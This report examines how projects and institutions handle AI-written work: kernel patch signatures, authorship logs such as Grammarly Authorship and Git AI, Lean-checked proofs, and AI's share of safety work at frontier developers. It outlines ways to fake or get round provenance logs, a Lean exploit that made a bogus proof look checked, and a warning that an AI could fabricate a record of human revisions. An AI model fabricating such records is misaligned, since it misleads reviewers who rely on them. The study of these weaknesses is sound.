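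NetBSD, another operating system, treats LLM-generated code as "tainted", and its commit guidelines require written approval from the core developers before anyone commits it. These guidelines apply to people with permission to change the code directly, a smaller and better-known group than everyone who might email a patch. NetBSD can also penalize them more heavily, because they have a position in the project to lose.

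In Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model of online platforms, a ban sets f to zero, because a patch disclosed as AI-written is worth nothing. A contributor who cannot write the patch by hand gains from concealing AI use unless the penalty is at least (1 − β)/β times the patch's value to them, where β is again the chance of being caught. The penalty must be at least two-thirds of that value if the project catches three in five, and at least four times the value if it catches one in five. A contributor who can return under a new email address avoids the penalty.

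A ban can still be worth having because it stops people who follow rules and lets a maintainer refuse a suspicious patch without arguing about its merits. A software project needs less proof to refuse a patch than a funder needs to accuse an applicant of misconduct, because nobody is entitled to have a patch accepted.

Some kernel developers would rather decide whose patches to review than which tools to allow. Jori Koolstra proposed in July that maintainers should be free to ignore what looks like slop without having to defend the decision, and that contributors should earn attention through useful work and involvement in the community. He tries to review patches from first-time contributors but skips a patch if it "reeks of AI". He said the kernel's mentorship programme has the same policy.

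Maintainers can check a contributor's record in a way they can't check a claim about AI. This disadvantages newcomers, who have no record, especially those whose own code happens to look machine-made. They may get no reply and never find out why. Stoakes agreed with Koolstra's idea but said he had found other people's second-guessing exhausting when he did this himself.

### Why the signature survives a lie

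Suppose a contributor has an agent write a fix for a network driver and submits it without mentioning the agent. They have broken the tag rule, but nobody can prove it. Their signature is the same as if they had written the code themselves. If the fix crashes servers six months later, the changelog still names them, and they cannot excuse themselves by revealing that Claude wrote it. Under the signature rule, they gain nothing by hiding the agent's role, and maintainers don't need to accuse anyone of hiding it.

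The rules around the signature also require work that a reviewer can test. Under the current Linux kernel instructions, an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug should try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. It must then write a fix, build it, confirm that it works, and state plainly what it could not test. It must never send anything itself. A maintainer can run the reproducer before and after applying the fix, and the result does not depend on who wrote either one.

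The licensing half of the signature is weaker. The signer certifies a right to submit the code, and that right does depend on where the code came from. If a model has reproduced a passage from a program with an incompatible licence, the signer may not know, and they could not find out by reading the patch carefully. They would be signing in good faith, like an inventor who overestimates their own contribution. The February tag would at least have given the project a partial list of patches to check after a court ruling.

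### Unread code and unknown signers

The duty to review AI-generated code is easy to ignore, because adding a signature takes a second and nobody sees whether the signer read the code. Corbet wrote in a social media post that people who submit a lot of machine-generated code probably don't understand it, and he doubted that they would stay to fix it. Reviewers can ask questions to check a contributor's understanding, but the contributor can pass them to the model that wrote the code. As the model's answers get better, reviewers learn less from them about whether the contributor understands the code.

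A signer may also be hard to identify. The kernel project asks contributors to sign with a known identity, which need not be a legal name, and it doesn't ask for identity documents. An established developer's signature leads to years of public work and usually to an employer, but a stranger's may lead only to an email account.

Even a real, named person may have little to lose. Koolstra complained of people who only want to tick "kernel contributor" off a list. Once their patch is accepted, the threat of having later patches ignored does not deter them. ICML could punish dishonest reviewers by rejecting their own papers, but there is no comparable penalty for a one-time kernel contributor.

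Responsibility then falls in practice on the maintainers who accept the patch and add their own signatures. They are known, care about their reputations, and will still be there when bug reports arrive. They also have to handle a record number of changes. A signature makes it possible to assign blame later, but it doesn't reduce the amount of code maintainers have to read.

AI tools now do some of that reading. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a separate effort, announced by Jakub Kicinski in August, that runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This review doesn't depend on knowing whether an AI wrote the patch. But a maintainer who signs a patch based on a bot's review, without reading the code, has done the same thing as the contributor who signed an agent's work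 unread.

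## Records of how the work was made

A signature on a kernel patch names the person responsible for it but doesn't show how they made it. Some tools try to record that history in a process log, which software writes while the work is going on. The log may include keystrokes, prompts or an AI agent's edits. It captures part of a text's history directly, whereas a detector has to infer that history from the final wording. But a log can miss events, and the person who controls it may be able to alter it.

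### Recording a document as someone writes it

Grammarly, which sells writing software, launched a feature called Authorship in August 2024. According to Grammarly (2024), the feature labels each piece of text as it enters the document, rather than analysing the finished text for signs of AI.

Writers can turn on Grammarly's Authorship feature in Google Docs or Microsoft Word and give it access to their clipboard. It labels typed words as typed and checks where pasted text was copied from, so it can tell whether the text came from ChatGPT or Wikipedia, for example. It labels pasted text "unknown" if the writer refused clipboard access or copied from a private browsing window. It has separate labels for typed text with corrected grammar and for text that Grammarly's AI rephrased.

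Grammarly Authorship keeps its log encrypted on the writer's device until the writer asks for a report. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, its servers then hold the data for up to 24 hours, or for 12 months if the writer shares the report, unless the writer deletes it sooner. The report gives the percentages of typed and pasted text, colours each passage by source, and includes a full replay of the writing. St. John's University's *How do I view a student's Grammarly Authorship submission* tells instructors to open the student's link, read the summary, and then check the colours and the source details or replay.

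Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an independent test. The reviewer wrote an ordinary blog post, which Grammarly's report labelled 95% human. Another 3% was "unknown" because the reviewer had started the opening sentence in a different editor. The software also recognised an essay pasted from ChatGPT. But it labelled an essay that Google's Gemini generated inside the document as 100% unknown. After Grammarly's AI reworded that essay, the report's headline read 75% "Typed by a Human", although the details below put typing at 0%. Only a reader who looked past the headline could tell from the recorded writing time, a minute or two, that the essay was AI-generated.

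Grammarly's owner said it would change both labels. The reviewer still saw an appearance of self-dealing, because the company sells the rewording tool and the report.

Honest writers can also get a misleading report. Each device keeps its own data, so if a student starts an essay at home and continues it on a library computer, the report marks the earlier writing as "unknown". In Word, tracking may become unreliable after 20 pages.

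Grammarly says that academic integrity violations at one community college fell by 96% after the college adopted the company's software. The figure counts recorded violations, so it could reflect fewer accusations as well as less cheating.

### Tying code to the session that produced it

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that can show which commit last changed a line, but not whether a person or an AI wrote it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording that. Cursor makes an AI code editor, and its draft describes a record that lists:

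- the file and the range of lines
- the contributor, as human, AI, mixed or unknown
- the model
- a link to the conversation that produced the code.

To find out who wrote a line of code, a reviewer looks up the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit and finds the matching range. A valid record needs only a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files with line ranges. The draft format has no signature field and doesn't specify where to store the records. *Agent Trace* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest from teams that need to trace changes.

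Git AI, an open-source tool, automatically records which lines of code came from a coding agent. Each time an agent edits a file, the tool compares the file with its previous state and credits the changed lines to the agent. It credits lines that change between agent runs to the developer. When the developer commits, the tool attaches a list of these credits to the commit as a Git note, an annotation stored alongside the commit. The list might credit lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file to one agent session and lines 9 and 22–30 to another. The session transcripts stay elsewhere, on the developer's machine or in a separate store.

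Git AI doesn't infer authorship from style, so a programmer's plain style can't cause it to label their code as AI-generated. It can still miss AI work. Its *Changelog* says that updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor "each silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI adapted. An earlier bug credited some of an agent's lines to the human. A developer could therefore hand over a false record without knowing it. Code pasted from a chatbot's website would presumably also be credited to the developer, since they make the edit.

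### Making a record hard to alter

Git AI rewrites its notes whenever a developer reorganises the project's history, because the commits then get new identifiers. Anyone with write access to the repository can also change a note without changing the commit it describes, so the notes need more protection if they have to convince a sceptic.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good cryptographic hash nobody can construct a second file that has the same one. Agent Trace's sample record uses a non-cryptographic hash, built for speed, with only about 4.3 billion possible values. That is enough to follow a block of code as it moves around a project but not enough to prevent forgery.

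Hashes can also link a series of drafts. If H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(draft 1), h₂ = H(draft 2, h₁), h₃ = H(draft 3, h₂).

A change to draft 1 alters h₁ and so every hash after it. But someone who holds all the drafts can change one and quickly recompute the chain, so the chain protects the record only if an outsider already has one of the hashes.

A timestamping service can be that outsider. The author sends it the hash, and the service adds the time and signs the result without seeing the document. This proves that the draft existed by that time, but not that it was new, since anyone can get a stamp today for a file they wrote last year.

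A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file. Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, points out that an author's own signature doesn't show how they made the work, because the author could have a model write the text, invent intermediate drafts and sign them all. agentdiff, another tool for tracking AI code, signs its records, which guards against tampering by others but gives little protection against a developer who controls the key. If the AI provider signs the record, the author can't alter it without the provider's help.

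### Checking a signed session log

Suppose Ana, a biologist, spends 70 minutes with a chatbot on 3 March. She pastes in a 2,000-word draft and asks for clearer English. The provider saves the prompts, the replies, the model version and the times in one file, and signs the file's hash. A timestamping service stamps it at 15:12. (Agent Trace has no place for such a signature, so this log is better than what that format offers.)

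In June an editor receives the manuscript and the log, and checks them in four steps:

1. The editor recomputes the hash of the log. It matches the signed one, so nobody has changed the file since the provider signed it.
2. The provider's public key confirms the signature, so the log came from the provider's system and Ana did not write it herself.
3. The timestamp shows that the log existed by 15:12 on 3 March.
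4. The chatbot's last reply shares 1,900 of its 2,000 words with the manuscript, so the session produced this wording.

The editor now has good evidence that the session happened by that date and produced this text. But Ana may have written the draft herself over two weeks, or she may have got it that morning from another company's chatbot on her phone. The log, including the hash, would be identical in both cases. In Bull and Watson's terms, she could produce this document either way, so it can't show where the draft came from.

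A log can prove what happened in the recorded session, but not that nothing relevant happened outside it. Better cryptography doesn't solve this completeness problem, because the log is genuine and any outside event was never recorded.

### Composing or copying

Ana could also record herself typing the draft, but she might be copying it from her phone. Condrey, who develops Witnessd, says that a person who types out AI text produces valid evidence. At 52 words a minute, the average in a study of 168,000 typists, copying 2,000 words takes about 40 minutes. That takes more effort than leaving out an AI statement, but not much for someone who wants a publication or a grant.

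Some researchers hope to use typing rhythm to distinguish composing from copying. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measures the correlation between the length of the pause before each word and the difficulty of what comes next. People who are composing tend to pause before hard passages, while people who are copying keep a steadier pace. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying, but these figures come from different datasets, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the people and their tasks.

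Condrey then trained a classifier on seven features of typing, using essays by 4,971 writers, and tested it against four kinds of faked session. Given one genuine session and one fake, it would rank the genuine one higher about 83% of the time. But if the scores for genuine and fake sessions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine writers would catch only about 16% of the fakes, and one that wrongly flags 5% would catch about 38%. The text detector Pangram did far better against AI imitations in Epoch AI's test.

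The errors also affect some writers more than others. Slow typists and people writing in a second language pause so often that their copying can look like composing. People who dictate leave no keystrokes. When someone types by eye movement, the timing reflects the equipment more than the writer's thinking. These writers would need another way to show that the work is theirs.

### Faked records

*A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a more basic problem, "trust inversion". Designers of security systems usually assume that the machine reporting the evidence is cooperative. In authorship verification, the evidence comes from a computer owned by the person being checked, who may have a reason to fake it.

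As someone types, Witnessd adds delays too short to notice, which it computes from a secret and the state of the document. In tests, all 1,000 genuine records passed verification and all 30,000 attempted forgeries failed. But the very long odds against forgery apply only if the forger doesn't have the secret, and in practice the secret is on the writer's own computer. Condrey accepts that someone with deep enough control of that computer could extract it.

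Written accounts of the process are easier to invent. Loi published his paper on AI-assisted philosophy with an archive of its making, including logs of each revision, which the models drafted under his direction. He warns that an AI could also generate a record showing the expected number of human corrections when no person had made any. He argues that readers with different ideas of authorship would look for different things, so one fabricated record could not satisfy them all. That might be true for a philosophy paper with many critical readers, but an editor with a standard checklist would be much easier to satisfy.

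### Who benefits from a log

Logs are most useful to people who want to prove a claim about their own work. A student accused of using a chatbot only has to make the accusation implausible, and a replay of six hours of false starts and rewritten sentences does that well. Despite those criticisms, the Plagiarism Today reviewer would turn Authorship on for every assignment if they were an honest student.

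Condrey says that timestamps from outsiders force an accuser to be specific. The accuser has to allege something an expert can test, such as a clock set back between 14:00 and 14:47, rather than raise the vague doubt that the record "could have been faked", which nobody can answer.

An institution looking for concealed AI use needs a complete log, but only the author knows whether the log is complete. The author chooses which documents to record and on which device. Grammarly tells students that it never sends a report to their professor automatically. A student hiding AI use can share a report from a recorded session that shows none, or say that they forgot to turn recording on.

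Making logs compulsory removes the second excuse, but it also leads people to work with the log in mind. The law firm Sterne Kessler suggests that companies require a set number of rounds with the AI, perhaps five or ten, before scientists can request a patent filing, to show real engagement. But a scientist who would have accepted the first answer can click through nine more, and the log will look the same as a careful colleague's. The firm also advises keeping some of the data but perhaps not all, so a court would see only what the company chose to keep. Its reason is that a detailed prompt log can support an inventor as a signed notebook does, but an opponent can also use it against them.

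Voluntary logs can put pressure on people who don't keep them. In Dye's model of company managers, those with bad news can hide it by staying silent because some silent managers have nothing to report. Once most honest writers have a replay to show, there are fewer innocent reasons for lacking one, so not having one looks like an admission. People who dictate, switch between computers or dislike being recorded would then come under suspicion.

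### Controlled environments

A log is nearly complete when the institution controls everything the author can use. For example, in a supervised exam room with no phones and the university's computers, students have no second device on which to consult a chatbot.

Protected hardware provides part of this control outside the exam room. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* proposes running the recording software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the computer's owner can't tamper with. At the strictest level, the system also ties the evidence to the input hardware. These protections make the log hard for the owner to edit, but the owner can still copy from a phone next to the keyboard unless somebody watches the room.

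Supervision is practical for a three-hour exam but not for a paper that takes a year. Even in the exam room, a candidate can write out an argument that they learned from a chatbot the night before. Employers can monitor part of the work. A company can install Git AI on every work computer and require staff to use approved agents there, which gives it a fairly full record of ordinary work but not of what a developer asks a chatbot at home.

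### Records that AI companies hold

An AI provider's records are more reliable than the author's, because the provider has no stake in the paper and the author can't edit its servers. Agent Trace draws on such records by linking each range of lines to a conversation, which the tool's vendor may store. The link helps a reviewer only if the vendor still has the conversation and lets the reviewer open it. On Git AI's platform, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. This protects privacy, but it means that someone who may have a reason to hide the transcript decides whether a reviewer sees it. Git AI is also now part of OpenAI, which sells Codex, one of the coding agents whose work Git AI records.

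A journal editor or a university can ask an author to export their chats but can't compel the provider to release them. Courts and investigators have more power. In the United States, investigators generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored messages from the company that holds them, while a party to a civil lawsuit usually has to demand them from the user. It is less settled how far these rules cover chatbot conversations. Deleting a conversation may not remove it. In 2025, during The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of people with no connection to the case.

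Legal process of this kind suits a dispute over a valuable patent, but people are unlikely to go to court over a paragraph in a journal article or a student's essay.

Even full access to one provider's records wouldn't show whether an author used a rival's chatbot, an account in someone else's name, or a model running on their own computer. Covering just the first two cases would require every provider to keep everyone's conversations and search them on request. That would expose the private questions of millions of people to check a much smaller number of authors, and it would still miss models run on an author's own computer.

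### The cost of being recorded

Even a voluntary log exposes a lot about the writer. Grammarly's includes text that the writer typed and then deleted, the names of websites they copied from, and their prompts to AI tools. The company warns that other people who use the same computer may see the log while the writer is logged in. A writer can leave the replay out of a shared report, but it is the most convincing part, so an accused student who omits it to protect their privacy weakens their defence.

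Even if no student shares a report, Grammarly gives university administrators totals for typed, copied and AI-generated text, along with the ten most common outside sources. Recording is on by default in Grammarly's own editor for education, according to *Authorship Launches in Docs with Agents, Creating More Transparency and Better Experiences* from Superhuman, Grammarly's parent company.

Typing rhythm is itself sensitive because it can identify a person. Condrey's classifier would round timings to the nearest few milliseconds, which blurs the quick finger movements that identify a typist but barely affects a two-second pause for thought. Condrey calculated how much privacy this would protect but has not yet tested the estimate on rounded data.

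*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A writer could prove that their typing log passes a set of tests while keeping the log private. The proof is only as reliable as those tests, and the paper acknowledges that when someone mixes AI passages into genuine writing, a pasted passage is hard to tell from an unusually large revision.

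Employers can also use records of how code was written to evaluate the people who wrote it. Git AI's dashboards show team leads how their teams use AI, which pull requests they produce and what return the company gets on its spending. Developers who expect managers to judge them by those figures have a reason to do some of their work on a computer without Git AI.

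## Computer-checked proofs: accepting work without knowing its origin

A process log can't prove who did a piece of work, because something relevant may have happened outside the log. In October 2026, computer scientists accepted one of the most surprising results in their field without needing such a record. OpenAI announced on 26 October that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation within hours. Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that he had not verified the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

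The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment can take 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

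steps. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, a programming language and proof checker, which is a large part of why other researchers could accept the result so quickly.

### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines an even number as twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2j and 2k, they must then name the whole number whose double is the sum, which is j + k, and cite the arithmetic rule that gives 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already checked, or from a short list of axioms. If they named j × k instead, the kernel would reject the proof.

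The kernel receives a statement and a proof, with no information about who wrote them. An author who falsely claims to have found a proof without a chatbot's help submits the same file as one who discloses that help. Neither the author's reputation nor the use of AI affects whether the proof passes. In Bull and Watson's terms, a checked proof is hard evidence that the theorem is true, because nobody can produce one for a false statement unless the checking is defective. It is not evidence of authorship, since people and machines can both produce one.

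Hiding AI use therefore makes no difference to whether Lean accepts a proof. The check also can't produce a false accusation of AI use. The burden falls on authors whose correct arguments are hard to translate into Lean. Fortnow (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, gives the example of a classic proof about randomised algorithms. It relies on a computer being able to combine a few simple operations on bits in a reasonable time. This is so obvious that he didn't mention it when he presented the proof in 2025, but spelling it out for Lean is very complicated. Some of the papers that OpenAI released in early October had no Lean version at first, although the company soon added one for a major result on computing with little memory.

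### What the reader still has to trust

Anyone who accepts a result because Lean checked it still relies on three things:

| What the reader trusts | What could go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A bug lets it accept an invalid step | Run the proof through several independently written kernels |
| The axioms | An extra assumption does the work of the missing proof | List the axioms and allow only the standard ones |
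| The formal statement | It differs from the theorem that people think it expresses | Read the statement and its definitions |

Researchers have written independent kernels to check proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the first complete alternative to Lean's own checker. It runs 20–50% slower and can check Lean's whole mathematical library. Carneiro also proved that parts of the kernel are correct.

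In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a way to make a bogus Lean proof look genuine. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two ways of computing a short slice of text. When the slice began at an extremely distant position, one returned nothing and the other returned the whole text. The company used this to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean's editor displayed the blue marks that normally indicate a checked theorem.

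The trick depended on a command that tells Lean to trust the result of compiled code, not on a flaw in the kernel. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, so anyone who listed the axioms would have seen it. The Lean team merged a first fix within about three hours and finished the repair five days later. Anthropic had announced a genuine 13-million-line proof of the same theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing proof.

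Lean's reference manual does consider a proof's origin, grouping unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those written to mislead the checker. For both, it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and the tool tests whether the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by every kernel. An author who hid an AI's role might persuade a reader to rely on the blue marks alone, but a reader who runs this strict check on every proof doesn't need the author's account. A false proof could then pass only through a defect in the tool or its protections, a defect shared by all the kernels, or a mistake in the trusted statement.

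Only a person can decide whether a formal statement matches the intended claim, but this takes far less reading than checking the proof would. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that, for ten results OpenAI released with Lean proofs, a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with the claims instead of reading 249 pages of argument.

In the Exponential Time case, the Lean version of the theorem has (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but Lean has checked only the weaker one. Reading the statement also helps avoid overestimating what the theorem means. If the logarithms are to base 2 and the hidden constant is 1, the paper's bound only drops to 2^(n/2) when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. So the theorem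 overturns a belief about the limits of computing but doesn't provide a faster way to solve any puzzle that people have.

### Errors in proofs that people wrote

Human authorship did not guarantee correctness even before AI arrived. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper claiming to prove that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity (2025), printed a paragraph calling on the publisher to investigate how the paper passed peer review. The paper's authors have published a reply. In Lean, such an assumption would have to appear as a proved theorem or an extra axiom,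 so a referee could not overlook it by reading too quickly.

A larger test came from the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups (a group is a mathematical description of symmetry). About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the whole proof into Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code.

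The agents found 34 major logical deviations in the published arguments, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report. The most serious was in John Walter's 1986 proof of a theorem that the classification needs. One of the proof's key claims was false, and the agents had a specific group as a counterexample. Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the field, on a new theorem that closed the gap. The classification still holds, but the false claim had stood for 40 years in a proof that nobody doubted was written by a human.

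### Credit and priority

A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Lean would have accepted them, because it checks whether a proof is correct and does not search for earlier publications.

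Priority is harder to settle when two teams work at the same time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict an infinite speed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge had used a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted Lean files that anyone could check, while OpenAI, according to The Next Web, had so far only described its proof to reporters. The files are good evidence of what the two mathematicians had when they posted them, but they can't show what OpenAI's staff or models knew.

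OpenAI says in a statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. An author who consults a chatbot normally knows it, but OpenAI does not fully know where its proof came from, so even complete honesty would leave the question open. OpenAI also argues that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Such differences are reasonable evidence against copying, but weaker evidence that its models had no hint about which method to try. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider risk for researchers who bring unpublished ideas to these companies' tools.

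The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to another argument over credit. *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Alpöge, by then identified as a mathematician at Anthropic, suggested that OpenAI's results drew on existing work. Anthropic's paper names Claude as its only author and says that the model found the core algorithm with no human intervention, according to *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布* (新智元, 2026). The medical journals' committee would not allow Claude to be listed as the author.

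A company that sells AI gains by showing that its model needed little human help, whereas an economist publishing in a journal may lose credit by admitting to an AI's help. Outsiders can check Anthropic's theorem, but they have to trust the company's account of how it was discovered.

### Understanding the result

In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls that his doctoral adviser asked him to read a handwritten proof in 1985. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present it, the adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof instead. "I had nothing," he writes. Lean likewise checks the steps of a proof without explaining the intuition behind it.

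When a person wrote a proof, at least one person usually understood it and could answer questions. That is no longer certain. OpenAI released 712 papers on 6 October, and mathematicians complained that they were badly written. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had criticised the 2025 journal article with Allender, called the release a denial-of-service attack on mathematicians. For its results of 26 October, the company instead asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the manuscripts. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes these manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to help. Williams said that much of the refutation might be routine but that two or three parts looked alien to him.

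People can sometimes close this gap quickly. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler refutation, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, however, Henry Yuen says he will need time to digest an AI proof of a result he had hoped to prove since 2016. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, and is pleased that it begins where his own paper stopped. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress.

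University departments need to know what a candidate understands and can do, and they can no longer infer this from a correct theorem. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once departments use AI disclosures to judge theorists, people will write the disclosures carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Theorists' papers list authors alphabetically, so departments already relied on recommendation letters to learn who had contributed what, and AI now seems to write many of those letters.

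He endorses guidelines from a group of theory faculty that avoid asking about AI. Departments would consider at most three works dated July 2026 or later, chosen by the candidate, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before, for example in a blackboard talk. A candidate who got a theorem from a model could still pass, but only after learning it well enough to answer an expert's questions, which takes much more effort than writing a vague disclosure. The department still wouldn't know whether the candidate could have found the theorem. The test may also underrate people who understand their work but explain it poorly under pressure.

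### Claims that no program can check

Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a proof contains everything needed to check it. Fortnow (2025) remarks in *Our Days Are Numbered* that the field has no replication crisis like those in other sciences. Most claims in medicine, engineering and AI safety have no equivalent of the kernel. A medical paper summarises events the reader did not witness, so the reader needs to know where the data came from. If an author had a model invent the patients, the tables could still be consistent and the statistics correct.

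Other researchers can check such a claim with fresh data. Insilico's phase III trial of rentosertib will test whether the drug works in new patients, whoever conceived the molecule. Rai's proposed credibility standard for patents also focuses more on the invention than on its origin. But replication takes years, and it can wrongly support a false claim or reject a true one.

Suppose researchers test 100 drugs, of which 10 work. Each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. On average, the first round approves 8 working drugs and 4.5 useless ones, so more than a third of the approvals are mistaken. If independent teams repeat the trials on the approved drugs, about 6.4 working drugs and 0.2 useless ones pass again. About 3% of the remaining approvals are mistaken, but the two rounds have also rejected more than a third of the working drugs.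 A third round would remove more of the useless drugs, but also more of the working ones.

Engineers can test a product without asking who designed it, but tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try. The reproducer that the Linux project asks for can show that a patch fixes one bug, but not that it introduces no others. Engineers can prove theorems about some programs and designs, but those proofs apply to a model of the device, which may omit the fault that matters. A new design also lacks the long record of safe use that people rely on when they board an aeroplane without understanding how it flies.

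A grant proposal offers even less to check because it describes experiments nobody has done yet. There are no results to reproduce until the funder has paid for the work.

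## Safety work done with AI at frontier developers

No proof checker can verify a company's claim that its new AI model is safe to release. The company supports the claim with safety work, which includes evaluations of what the model can do, research and code meant to make it behave safely, and reports that weigh the remaining risk. AI systems now take part in much of this work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Only the company knows how much of the reasoning behind its published conclusions came from a model.

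Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its code Claude writes, and it can gain by reporting heavy use because it sells AI. The headline figures cover the whole company and don't separate the code that tests a model's safety from the code that runs a website.

### Counting AI's share

Code is the easiest part to count, because a company can log which changes came from an agent. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the share given in its title. In August, the company's risk report attributed a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) described a securities filing that put the share above 90%. Investors can sue over a false statement in such a filing, which gives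 it more weight than a blog post. They still can't see how Anthropic counts a line that Claude wrote and an engineer changed.

AI can write a large share of the code without doing a similar share of the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed in an October 2025 post that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Bottlenecks also limit the gain. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster.

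The available measures differ greatly, partly because they count different things. One comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Another, a staff survey, comes from the news site Tokenfeed, which also reports that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower.

| What the figure measures | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
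| Share of code contributions that Claude wrote, September 2026 | Over 90% | Securities filing |
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Over 45 times | Securities filing |
| Employees' estimate of their own speed-up | 4 times | Survey of 130 staff |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led, August 2026 | 26% | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's benchmark index |

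The 26% figure covers research as well as code, so it is the most relevant to safety work. Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* on the technology site Engadget. The rating scale builds on criteria from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company says that people supervised the work Claude led.

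A share like this can rise even if Claude takes over no work from people. If a team does 100 tasks itself and then has Claude run 35 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, though the team still does the same 100. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure.

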